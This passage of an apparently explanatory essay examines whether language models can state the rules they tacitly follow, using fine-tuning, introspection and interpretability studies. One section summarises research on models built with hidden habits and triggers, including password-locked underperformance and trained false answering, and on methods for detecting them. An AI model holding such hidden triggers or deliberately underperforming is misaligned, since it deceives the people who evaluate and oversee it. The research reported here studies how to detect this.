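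Linguists do the same kind of work when they infer a rule from a page of unfamiliar words. Gašper Beguš and colleagues gave models such tasks, including inferring sound rules in languages the researchers had invented. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons in writing before it answers, did far better than the others. The models could not have read a description of these invented languages, so a correct rule had to come from the data.

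Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on rules that they had to use as well as state. Their benchmark, Hero's Journey, is a set of text adventure games. A warrior must work out which weapon will defeat a guardian, using only accounts of earlier fights. In one game, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon and its role determines the colour. In another, one role overrides everything else. Half of the games involve hidden steps instead of weapons, such as a ritual that must come before or after a purchase. The accounts always contain enough evidence to identify the rule, mixed with irrelevant stories.

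The researchers asked each model to describe the rule, and another model scored the description from 0 to 2. They measured use of the rule by multiplying the success rate by an efficiency score,

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

where t is the number of attempts the model needed and n is the number it would need to try every option. If n is 10, success at the first attempt scores 1, at the second 0.44 and at the tenth 0.

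Six models played the games, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. Seven people, two of them linguists, played some of the same games. People outscored the strongest model by an average of 13% on using the rules and 30% on stating them. Across all combinations of model and game, the correlation between stating a rule and using it was 0.54. For people it was 0.85, though this figure is rough because there were so few participants. The models' correlation was stronger for rules about weapons (0.72) than for rules about steps (0.36).

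Some models played fairly well in games whose rules they could hardly describe, and did better than people who had missed the rule. For at least one game, Zheng and colleagues found a simpler explanation than tacit knowledge. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did best in that game when they had seen only part of the evidence, and got worse when they had seen enough to identify the rule. Their scores followed the success rate expected from guessing among the weapons already mentioned. The models had probably copied a weapon from the accounts and had no rule to state.

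Judging a model only by how it plays a game can also underestimate what it knows. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher when the researchers asked which weapon or step was needed than when it had to act out the whole game.

The six models were mostly small or inexpensive, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better. Replacing the fantasy names with nonsense words made little difference, which suggests the models were not relying on associations from their training text.

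These tests measure how well a model can infer a rule from examples it is given, as a linguist would. The model might be able to use the same skill to work out a tacit rule from sentences it generates itself, but a correct answer on these tests isn't evidence that it can report a rule it absorbed in training. To test that, researchers have to ask for the rule without providing examples.

### Rules learned only in training

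Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, did this with arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on short programs, each showing one input and one output of a function with a meaningless name. One program might show that "rkadzu" turns 5 into 19. Then, in a new conversation with no examples, they asked the model to define the function. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and they had never trained it to give definitions. It could correctly define most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, and even unusual ones such as x + 883, but it had trouble with some that combined multiplication and addition.

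In another task, the training documents gave only the distances from "City 50337" to places at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city it was, the model named the right one (Paris, for example) 56% of the time. In a third task, the models had to learn how often a coin landed heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% one with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips, and the models' accuracy was low. Still, for 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, one could identify the right coin from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers.

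GPT-3.5 had probably formed some representation of the function during training. Treutlein and colleagues think it unlikely that the model instead recalled some training examples when asked and worked out the rule on the spot, because it did worse when they put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and again allowed no written reasoning.

These definitions meet the requirements for a stated rule well, because the random names rule out copying and anyone can apply "add 14" to a new number. They are good evidence that a model trained only on examples can state the rule it learned, so GPT-3's failure on ArticulateRules was not a general limit on language models. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of rule, and it is hard to say which difference mattered more.

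English grammar is harder to test this way. Every example of "rkadzu" includes the function's name, which the model can associate with what it learns and the researcher can use in a question. A phrase like "big red ball" doesn't name the rule it follows. Treutlein and colleagues tried a version without names, which is closer to how adjective order appears in training text. Each training document used one of two functions, and the model had to identify the pair from multiple-choice options. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both learned to predict the outputs, but GPT-3.5 answered questions about the functions poorly, though better than its baseline.

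Jan Betley and colleagues reported a similar result for habits in 2025. According to *Self-Interpretability*, they fine-tuned models on examples that showed risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour without describing it, and the models could then report their new attitude to risk. But training a model to take risks might also, as a side effect, make it more likely to call itself a risk-taker. Its report would then be accurate without depending on the habit it describes.

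*Self-Interpretability* tested whether models could report numerical weights, which are more precise than a general attitude. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is buying a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, such as ceiling height. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version on 50 choices by each character, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily each feature counted. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights revealed by the models' choices. Before fine-tuning, the models could not guess the weights from common sense, and the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

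A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the real weights (0.54²). Someone relying on the reports would often predict the wrong choice. Training the models to report the weights of half the characters improved their reports about the other half. Training them on all 100 characters also improved their reports about preferences the researchers had not trained into them. When the models chose on behalf of new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

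The result for new characters is more relevant to grammar, because those preferences came from the models' ordinary training. But common sense might also suggest those preferences, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would like. The experiment did not test whether the models produced their reports by introspection.

### When the skill comes before the description

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models and saved copies during training. These copies show when a model becomes able to report some of what it learns from examples. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. After 1,000 steps, the choices of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it was supposed to learn, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with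 its own choices. By step 3,000 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

At step 1,000, the model chose skillfully but could not describe its own preferences. The fully trained model could, so a test at step 1,000 would have given a result that no longer held by the end of training. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose almost equally well but never reported their preferences accurately. Two of them ended with reports that tended to be the reverse of their choices. Atkinson and colleagues could not explain this reversal.

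They did find a possible reason for the delay. When they removed the adapter's weights layer by layer, they found that the later copy stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first copy did. Perhaps the model can put information into words only if that information is available at an early enough layer. To test this, they trained adapters on just the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B. These versions reported their preferences much better than versions whose later layers could also change.

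This makes Christiano's "last mile" somewhat more concrete. A model may already be able to put preferences into words, yet store a particular preference where the mechanism for doing so cannot access it. If grammar works the same way, a model might be able to describe some grammatical rules but not others, depending on where in the network it applies them.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for evidence that the reports and the choices had a common cause. They measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to each task, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 for 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that did not. Individual scores overlapped, so the method is better at distinguishing the groups than at classifying a single model. Still, it comes closer than any accuracy test to showing that a report depends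 on what it describes.

The delay may not be general. The Qwen model's reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training when it could reason in writing before answering the questions. Google's Gemma 4 31B also learned to report accurately, but without the long delay. A model's apparent inability to report what it knows may therefore depend on whether it could reason before answering.

### When training makes a rule harder to state

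*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a model that learned a restriction and became worse at naming what it avoided. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, but never stated the restriction to the model. One version was trained on recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and another was rewarded for leaving them out.

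| | Before training | Trained on edited recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Avoided ingredients it names, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Includes at least one when describing a chef's recipe | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The drop in the second row is hard to interpret as a loss of self-knowledge, because the untrained model had no restriction to report. It listed a few of the ingredients as ones it would avoid, but kept using them. The low scores after training are more informative, and the third row suggests a reason for them. The trained models also stopped mentioning the ingredients when asked what a chef would use. They seem to have learned to suppress certain words whatever the subject, and stating the restriction requires those words.

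Adding 20 examples that stated all five ingredients to the edited recipes did not help the model name more of them. Agarwal still argues that the problem is specific to producing a list. When he asked a model which ingredients it would personally use for a dish, its answers agreed with its recipes on whether to include each of the five ingredients 87.8% of the time. Always guessing the more common choice for each ingredient would have scored 77.4%. But this model left garlic out of only 19% of its recipes, so it is very unlikely to be one of the two versions that avoided all five ingredients about 90% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what those versions could report.

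The experiment tested only one small model, with a restriction on words, and most rules of grammar are not restrictions of that kind. But a rule about sentences that never occur could cause a similar difficulty. Lupyan found that base models struggle to write ungrammatical sentences on purpose, and a model that cannot readily produce "the red big ball" may also struggle to use that phrase as an example of what the rule forbids.

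### The right habit with the wrong condition

If a plain question does not bring out what a model has learned, researchers can train the model to answer. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on models built to have known habits, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers trained a single adapter to make these models describe their habits, then tested it on models left out of the training. If the adapter works on a new model, it cannot have learned that model's habit from the descriptions used in training.

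Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried the published adapter on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden habits and one without. They asked 100 general questions, such as whether anything was unusual about how the model responds, and counted a success if any of five answers described the habit. The success rate was 100% for a model that slipped French phrases into its English and 0% for one that switched to French altogether. When the adapter missed a habit, nearly every answer confidently described some other habit instead of saying there was nothing to report.

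Their own method trains a separate adapter for each model. It represents the habit as the difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts. The adapter learns to keep that difference active while the model answers general questions about itself. The average success rate across the eight models was 66%, compared with 39% for the published adapter, and the share of all answers that described an invented habit fell from 59% to 29%.

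Because this method uses the fine-tuning data, an adapter could just repeat what the data contains. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked this by applying the method to copies of the French-switching model from different stages of training. The success rate was 8% or less for copies that had hardly learned to switch to French, and above 50% for copies that switched reliably. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned, and not only on the data the method used.

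Some models' descriptions of themselves seemed to go beyond their training data. One model was trained only to give false answers to trivia questions, but its answers about itself described a general tendency to say untrue things, and it did give false answers more widely. An automatic judge classed 420 of 500 answers from this model as general descriptions. But people who checked a sample of the judge's decisions across several models agreed with only about 30% of its "general" labels, so the real number is probably much smaller.

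Most of these habits appear only under a particular condition, and the models often described the habit correctly but invented the condition. The French-switching model switched to French when the prompt began with a made-up marker, but it might report that it switches when the user greets it in Spanish. Kutsyk and Zieliński scored only the habit, so they counted such an answer as a success. They also cite work by Atticus Wang and colleagues, which found that models' unaided reports are much less reliable when a habit depends on a narrow trigger.

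A model's report of dangerous behaviour is a useful warning even if it gives the wrong trigger, but a grammar rule with the wrong condition is nearly worthless, because the condition is most of the rule. A reader who knows only that English verbs sometimes end in "-s" needs to know when they do, and the answer "when the sentence is about the past" would lead that reader to the wrong form almost every time.

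## Regularities that may have no short statement

Sometimes the condition in a rule is too long to state. A model may choose between two phrases by adding up thousands of small influences, none of which matters much alone. Even a model with perfect access to its own workings could give only an approximation of the rule or an enormous list of influences.

### A rule that covers most of a preference

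English speakers usually say "salt and pepper", but "pepper and salt" is grammatical too, so the preference is a matter of degree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's preference between two orders is the sum of 401 influences, measured in log odds (the natural logarithm of one order's probability divided by the other's). Word length adds 1.5 in favour of the shorter word first. The other 400 influences, such as particular sounds and meanings, each add 0.05 in favour of one order or the other, independently and with no overall tendency.

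When someone asks for its rule, the model outputs "shorter word first". That rule alone would give the shorter-first order a probability of 82% in every pair. But the small influences might add 1.2 to the log-odds for "salt and pepper", raising the probability to 94%, and subtract 1.2 for "cats and rabbits", lowering it to 57%. The rule correctly predicts the preferred order in both pairs, but not that the preference is stronger for "salt and pepper".

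Over many pairs, the rule would pick the model's preferred order about 93% of the time. It would account for 69% of the variance in the log odds, because length contributes 1.5² = 2.25 and the other influences together contribute 400 × 0.05² = 1. Each extra sentence describing one of these small influences would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, so explaining 90% of the variance would take 270 more sentences. The model's answer is about as good as a short answer can be, and better access to its own workings wouldn't improve it.

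Real preferences of this kind also vary in strength. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how often each order occurs in large collections of text with the probabilities from six open models, using 75 pairs such as "men and women" in eight languages. The models often favoured the more common order, especially for strongly conventional pairs, but they matched the strength of the preference less well. In Turkish and Indonesian, many of Llama 3.1 8B's predictions favoured the more common order but were far from the true proportion. A test that only counts which order a model prefers will therefore make the model look closer to human usage than it is, and would do the same for a stated rule.

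A short rule that fits may exist even if researchers fail to find it. Dyer and colleagues' neural network predicted adjective order better than the linguists' factors did (88% against 71%), but a factor nobody has thought of might account for the difference. A convincing test has to estimate how much researchers have missed.

### Preferences among texts

A Stanford study attempts this for human preferences. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled a collection called CreativePreferences, with 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had already made in the ordinary course of things. Conferences had accepted some papers and rejected others, editors had picked stories for prizes, and readers had voted for jokes. From these the researchers built 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, and compared three ways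 of predicting what people preferred:

- a set of programs, which check such things as whether a code change makes failing tests pass;
- the programs plus a bank of written criteria, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles, which a language model scores for each text;
- a full model, which is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the texts and on which of them people preferred.

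They score each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing scores 0.5. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus that of the programs and criteria together. The share of the predictable preference that words can capture is

articulated share = (AUC of programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

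For votes on Reddit stories, this share is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%. The table shows one task from each field, with shares calculated from the reported AUCs.

| Field | What the models predict | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Votes for answers on Stack Overflow | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Law | Whether an agency answered a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
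| Journalism | Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Humour | Votes for jokes on Reddit | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Maths | Votes for answers on Math Stack Exchange | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Academia | How often others cite a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Fiction | Votes for stories on Reddit | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Spangher and colleagues put the share at 85% or more in coding, maths, journalism and law, and at 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The share varies more between individual tasks than between fields, as the maths votes show. Humour surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be one of the hardest fields to put into words.

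### Criteria that nobody has found

The gap would mean little if the search for criteria had stopped too early. Four automated methods proposed criteria over several rounds, and the bank also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. To estimate what was still missing, the researchers borrowed a technique that ecologists use for counting species. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to species already on the list, few species probably remain. Let μ be the fraction of the last round's proposals that were new, and G the improvement in AUC that the search has brought so far. Then

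value of the criteria not yet found ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ).

For the Reddit stories, μ was 0.367 and G was 0.015, so the missing criteria should add at most 0.009. Even with that gain, the criteria would reach only 0.674, far below the full model's 0.792.

The formula assumes that the search tends to find valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested it by cutting searches short and checking whether the later gains stayed within the formula's bound. The paper's main text says the bound held at all 30 points tested, but according to the detailed appendix it held at only 18 of them. Most of the failures came in the first two rounds. From the third round on, the bound held at 13 of 16 points, so it is a reasonable guide only late in a search.

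For four tasks, including the BBC articles, the allowance for missing criteria was large enough to close the gap. The stories are a much stronger case, because a single overlooked criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the most productive round of searching to do the same. Such a criterion could still exist, particularly since no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study.

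### Spurious cues and weak judges

The full model's advantage might also come from cues unrelated to quality, and timing is a serious candidate for the Reddit stories. Timing alone predicted votes with an AUC of 0.829, higher than the full model's. Controlling for timing cut the advantage from 0.097 to 0.037 in one analysis, but it stayed between 0.057 and 0.089 among stories posted at similar points in a thread.

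Spangher and colleagues also tried a stricter correction on thirteen tasks, subtracting the part of the full model's score that a list of known nuisances could predict. The full model then still beat the written criteria on only three tasks, including story votes and citations. They consider this correction too severe because it removes real quality along with the nuisances. A longer story, for example, may be better partly because it is longer. The objection is fair, but the gap is well supported on only those three tasks and remains uncertain on the other ten.

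Weak judges explain less of the gap between the criteria and the full model. Replacing the language model that scored the criteria with models from other families nearly always made the criteria less predictive, and combining seven judges on two tasks improved predictive performance by only about 0.005. The largest gain from rewriting the instructions for each judge was 0.05, on peer review, but the best result there was still 0.08 below the full model.

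Judges read one text at a time, a handicap that better instructions can't fix. Two people who examined texts with large gaps often mentioned novelty. "The idea is new" is easy to write as a criterion, but a judge can't apply it well without other texts to compare, whereas the full model has learned from thousands. To that extent, the gap reflects missing information rather than a criterion that can't be stated.

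In the most revealing test, a language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how people had voted, and the researchers trained a new model on the descriptions alone. It reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained similarly on the stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions preserved 77% of the stories' advantage over the criteria. In a smaller run, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference.

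So a description in words can capture most of what the full model uses about any particular story. But nobody managed to write down the rule for predicting votes from such descriptions, and the new model had to learn it from tens of thousands of examples. A pattern made of many small influences would produce this result, but so would a short rule that the search missed.

Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out some competing explanations for the gap, but have not shown that it is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. The gap tended to be larger where more people's judgements went into a label (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). They regard this as consistent with what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, but they did not test that directly.

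### From preferences to language

These results bear on facts about language only indirectly. Readers vote for a story partly because of its plot and topic, whereas "big red ball" and "red big ball" have almost the same content. The full model also learned from labelled preferences, so its success doesn't show that a language model picks up such patterns from ordinary text. The criteria came from other models and from people, and nobody asked the full model to state its own. The articulability gap therefore differs from the inarticulate gap, which compares a model's probabilities with its own answers.

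The method transfers to adjective order better than the findings do. By the same formula, the linguists' factors in Dyer and colleagues' study captured (71 − 50) / (88 − 50), or 55%, of what the neural network could predict about adjective order. That is close to the figure for fiction, which is surprising because adjective order looks much more rule-governed. But nobody has estimated what further factors would add, so the true share could be much higher.

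### Learning a new word for a pattern

A pattern can have a name even if it is hard to define. Most people can recognise irony, for instance, but would struggle to define it. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people need new words to discuss the concepts that models have learned. They propose adding a word to a model's vocabulary and training only that word's embedding, so the model's output stays the same when the word is absent.

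In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They took questions such as "How do I get promoted?", added a request for the kind of answer named by the new word, and paired each with a response that had a chosen trait, such as being a single sentence long. Training adjusted the new word's embedding until the word made such responses likely. They then asked the model what the word meant, although none of the training examples had described the trait.

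In an early experiment, the new word stood for single-sentence answers, and the model listed "lack" as one of its synonyms. According to Hewitt's post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers first took this for a failure, but they tested the word anyway by ending questions with "Give me a lack answer". The average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they produce similar behaviour in models. Similarly, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering.

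Hewitt and colleagues use what they call plug-in evaluation, in which they replace the new word with the model's own description of it and check whether the behaviour follows. To get fuller descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the replies into one instruction. On a scale where 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is that of the training examples, the new words averaged 92% across seven traits, the descriptions 83%, and the best single synonyms 39%.

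One trait, using the word "like" very often, was an exception to the average, and it comes closer than any of the others to a regularity of language. The new word reproduced it fully (103%), but the description reached only 32%. Even 32% may be too high, because Gemini may have noticed how often Gemma's replies used "like", without Gemma having described the habit.

A description can also pass the test for the wrong reason. For the trait of giving incorrect answers, the description scored 127%, more than the new word itself. But it was an instruction to reply with random words, misspellings and unfinished sentences, which is a different way of being wrong. "Lack" works on models but would mislead a person. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description is useful to the model that reads it, but a description meant for people has to be tested with people.

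New words might still help with grammar by giving a rule a name to ask about, like the function names in *Connecting the Dots*. A researcher could train a new word on phrases with the usual adjective order and then ask the model about the word. It is uncertain whether the model would answer well. Hewitt acknowledges in the post that nobody has worked out when models can describe what they learn in this way. Adjective order is less closely tied to particular words than some other traits are, and Hewitt asks whether models are less able to describe such traits.

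### Putting inner features into words

Another approach examines the model's activations instead of its answers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of features, chosen from thousands. A language model then labels each feature based on the passages where the feature is active. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example where four features were active on the word "growing", and the top two captured its form, "grow" with "-ing". Usually more features are active at once, and some are hard to interpret.

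Counting the features behind a model's preference could help show whether a regularity has a short statement, provided the features are labelled correctly. If switching off five features removed most of the model's preference for "big red ball" over "red big ball", their labels might amount to a usable statement of the rule. A list of five thousand labels could be complete but too long for anyone to use.

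Researchers often check a feature's label by testing whether it predicts when the feature is active. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model described each feature from the passages where the feature was most active, then used the description to predict the feature's activity in new passages. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version, with test prompts that should activate the feature and others that should not. For a feature labelled as Spanish language and culture, the researchers also altered the activations to see what effect the feature had.

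*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) builds this kind of causal check into its definition of meaning. Under that definition, a feature gets its meaning from its place in the causal chain from the prompt's words to the probability of a singular or plural verb. Yang and colleagues applied a similar principle to their word pairs. A probe on Qwen 3 4B's activations could partly recover the strength of each ordering preference, and pushing the activations in the probe's direction changed the model's probabilities. But the probe outputs only a number, so researchers still have to describe in words what that number depends on.

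Spangher and colleagues tried to do this for the Reddit stories and failed. They found 194 features in the full model that tracked what the written criteria had missed, and had a language model label the twelve strongest. When a judge scored the stories against the labels, the scores hardly followed the features, with correlations of 0.11 or less for eleven of the twelve, although the labels sound insightful (one is "domestic subversion via intimate voice"). Adding all twelve labels as criteria raised the AUC by only 0.007. Better labels might exist, so the failure doesn't prove that the features can't be described.

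Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, produce a full description instead of a label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the design, which uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. Since nobody has to supply correct descriptions, the method can bring up concepts that researchers did not think to look for.

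Descriptions of a model's activations can also include made-up details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that descriptions were informative for three Claude models but included verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training did not make these claims rarer. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details, so Chen scores usefulness and factual support separately. A revised training method, which models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, kept the gains in usefulness and limited the increase in unsupported details.

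*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge or show that a hint had misled the model. Every score improved early in training, but longer training lowered some, so better reconstruction does not guarantee a more informative description.

Grammar poses another difficulty, because the description "a child's big red ball" might let the reconstructor recover an activation quite accurately without mentioning the order of the adjectives. A researcher would need to swap the adjectives and see whether the description changes, and whether it gives the order as the reason.

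## An experiment that could decide the question

A model that judges sentences correctly may be unable to state the rule because its training text never described it. This is hard to check with ordinary training text, because the rules people write down are probably also the easiest to state. Researchers could test it by training models on texts that follow the same rule and differ only in whether they describe it.

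The proposed design below takes its parts from published experiments, but the figures for its results are invented. It uses two kinds of regularity. Researchers would plant the first kind in the training text of small models, where they can control every sentence. The second kind is natural rules of English that linguists first described after the cutoff date of a large model's training text.

### Training on filtered text

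Phrases like "a beautiful five days" are unusual because "a" comes before a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether small models could learn this pattern without seeing it. They removed the 2,448 examples they detected in 100 million tokens of training text, and repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same. A model passed a test item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of the items, and those trained on the filtered text passed 47%. Related phrases such as "a few days" seem to have helped, because removing them as well made the models worse.

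Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) later added further controls in *Under the Influence*. They trained pairs of models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Both models in a pair started from the same parameters, but one was trained on the full data and the other on data without the sentences that showed a construction. They attributed a correct preference to the removed sentences only if the first model had it and the second did not.

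Removing text can also harm a model for reasons unrelated to the construction. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the effects of removing two sets of sentences for each of 15 grammatical patterns. The first set was the 60,000 sentences that seemed to help the model most without being examples of the pattern, and the second was random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the first set lowered accuracy more for every pattern, by a median of about 12 percentage points. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) used another control, swapping sentences so that both versions of the training text had the same number of tokens.

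These experiments varied the examples that a model reads. The proposed experiment would keep the examples the same and vary the descriptions.

### Twin models and planted rules

Suppose two invented words, "dax" and "fep", both mean "several". A program replaces "several" with "dax" before nouns for people and animals and with "fep" before other nouns, so the model reads about "dax sailors" and "fep lamps". It leaves "several" in place before a few hundred nouns, which the researchers keep for testing.

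A planted rule should fit the rest of English reasonably well. When Misra and Mahowald replaced their construction with an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days", models trained on that text passed only 37% of the tests for the new order. They also found that models generalised better when a construction appeared with a wider variety of words, so "dax" and "fep" should appear with many different nouns.

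Researchers would plant forty rules in the training text, each with different words and conditions, and train twin models. Both models start from the same parameters and train on the same text in the same order, except for descriptions of the rules. The first model's text describes only rules 1 to 20, in passages such as grammar entries and teachers' corrections, and the second's describes only rules 21 to 40. Where one model's text has a description, the other's has a passage of the same length that uses the same phrases without explaining them.

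This isolates the effect of a rule never being written down, because the same rule is described to only one twin. Neither the rule's difficulty nor the number of examples can explain why only that twin states it. Nor can a general lack of practice with descriptions, since both twins were given descriptions of twenty rules. Descriptions might also improve a twin's predictions, so the main comparison should use rules that both twins follow about equally well.

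A third model, the control, would read text in which the program chose "dax" or "fep" at random. It would show how often a model states the right rule by guessing. All three models would then go through the same short post-training so that they can answer questions, and this training would contain none of the planted words.

It would also help to plant some patterns that a model should fail to state for a known reason:

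- The program assigns "dax" or "fep" to each noun at random and keeps to that choice, so there is no general rule.
- The choice depends on the sum of several hundred small influences, so there is no short statement.
- The text contains a false folk rule, such as characters who insist that "dax" means more than ten.

If the tests cannot identify these cases, researchers should not trust them on cases where the reason is unknown.

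### Natural rules and large models

Song and colleagues list December 2023 as the end of the training data for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. A regularity that linguists first described after that date could be suitable for testing either model, though a newer model would need a more recent discovery. OLMo 2 is the better choice because its developers are more open about its training data, which makes it easier to search for earlier descriptions of the regularity.

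Training a large model twice would cost too much, so natural rules have no twin model. Testing them can still show whether results from the small models hold for a large model and a rule that people actually follow.

### Seven steps

Both kinds of rule would go through the same procedure:

1. Confirm the regularity in usage. For a planted rule, check a sample of the program's replacements by hand. For a natural rule, use texts that played no part in its discovery, together with speakers' judgements.
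2. Search the training text for descriptions. Start with a broad search that returns many irrelevant passages, and use these to estimate how many descriptions a narrower search misses. Misra and Mahowald checked their filter in this way, and it found 17 of the 18 examples in their final hand-checked set.
3. Take the direct measure on new words. Compare the probabilities of "She counted dax otters" and "She counted fep otters", where "otters" is one of the reserved nouns. Use the base model, before any post-training.
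4. Ask for judgements of the same sentences, in both orders and in separate conversations.
5. Ask for the rule in several ways. One request might ask for a dictionary entry for "dax", another for advice to a learner, and another for a choice between four rules. Include no example sentences, and ask both with and without written reasoning.
6. Add hints, then a little training in reporting other rules. A correct hint might be that the choice depends on the noun, and a wrong one that it depends on the verb. For the training, use half of the rules for practice and the other half for testing, then swap them, as in *Self-Interpretability*.
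7. Give the stated rule to a reader who lacks it. The reader could be a person or a model that has never seen "dax" or "fep", and has to choose between them for the reserved nouns.

### How much a stated rule carries

The last step produces a score for how much of the model's knowledge its statement conveys:

share carried = (reader with the statement − reader without it) / (model − reader without it).

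Suppose the model prefers the right word in 92% of new pairs. A reader without the rule can only guess and gets 50%. With the model's statement of the rule, the reader gets 71%. The statement therefore carries (71 − 50) / (92 − 50) = 21/42, or half, of the model's advantage over guessing.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used the same formula for a different purpose. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels and measured how much of the performance gap between the two models the strong one recovered.

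*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published measure for explanations. Other models predicted how a model would answer related questions, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. The paper divides the gain in accuracy from seeing the explanation by the largest possible gain, assuming that predictions could reach 100% accuracy. Across 18 models, the result was between 11% and 37%. The 21-point gain in the example would count as 42% on this measure.

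The two ceilings suit different questions. The model in the example chooses the right word 92% of the time, so a statement of what it knows about the language need not do better. But a perfect account of the model's behaviour would also predict its mistakes, so researchers should also record how often the reader agrees with the model. If the reader, who is right 71% of the time, made mistakes unrelated to the model's, the two would agree on about 68% of pairs (0.71 × 0.92 + 0.29 × 0.08). Higher agreement could mean that the statement predicts some of the model's mistakes, or just that the same pairs are hard for both.

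A low score might also occur because the reader failed to apply a correct statement. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) found that models sometimes failed to learn a task from a correct description written by a person. *Instruction Induction* (2022) tested models' instructions by having another model carry them out, and used that model's score with human-checked instructions as an approximate ceiling. The proposed experiment should set a ceiling the same way. If the reader reached only 80% with the correct rule, the model's statement would have produced 21 of the 30 points that this reader could gain, or 70%.

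The score needs many test pairs. With 200 pairs, the reader's 71% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the share carried could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.64. With 2,000 pairs, the range narrows to about 0.45 to 0.55. The score is also unstable when the model barely beats the uninformed reader, so researchers should set a minimum accuracy for the model in advance.

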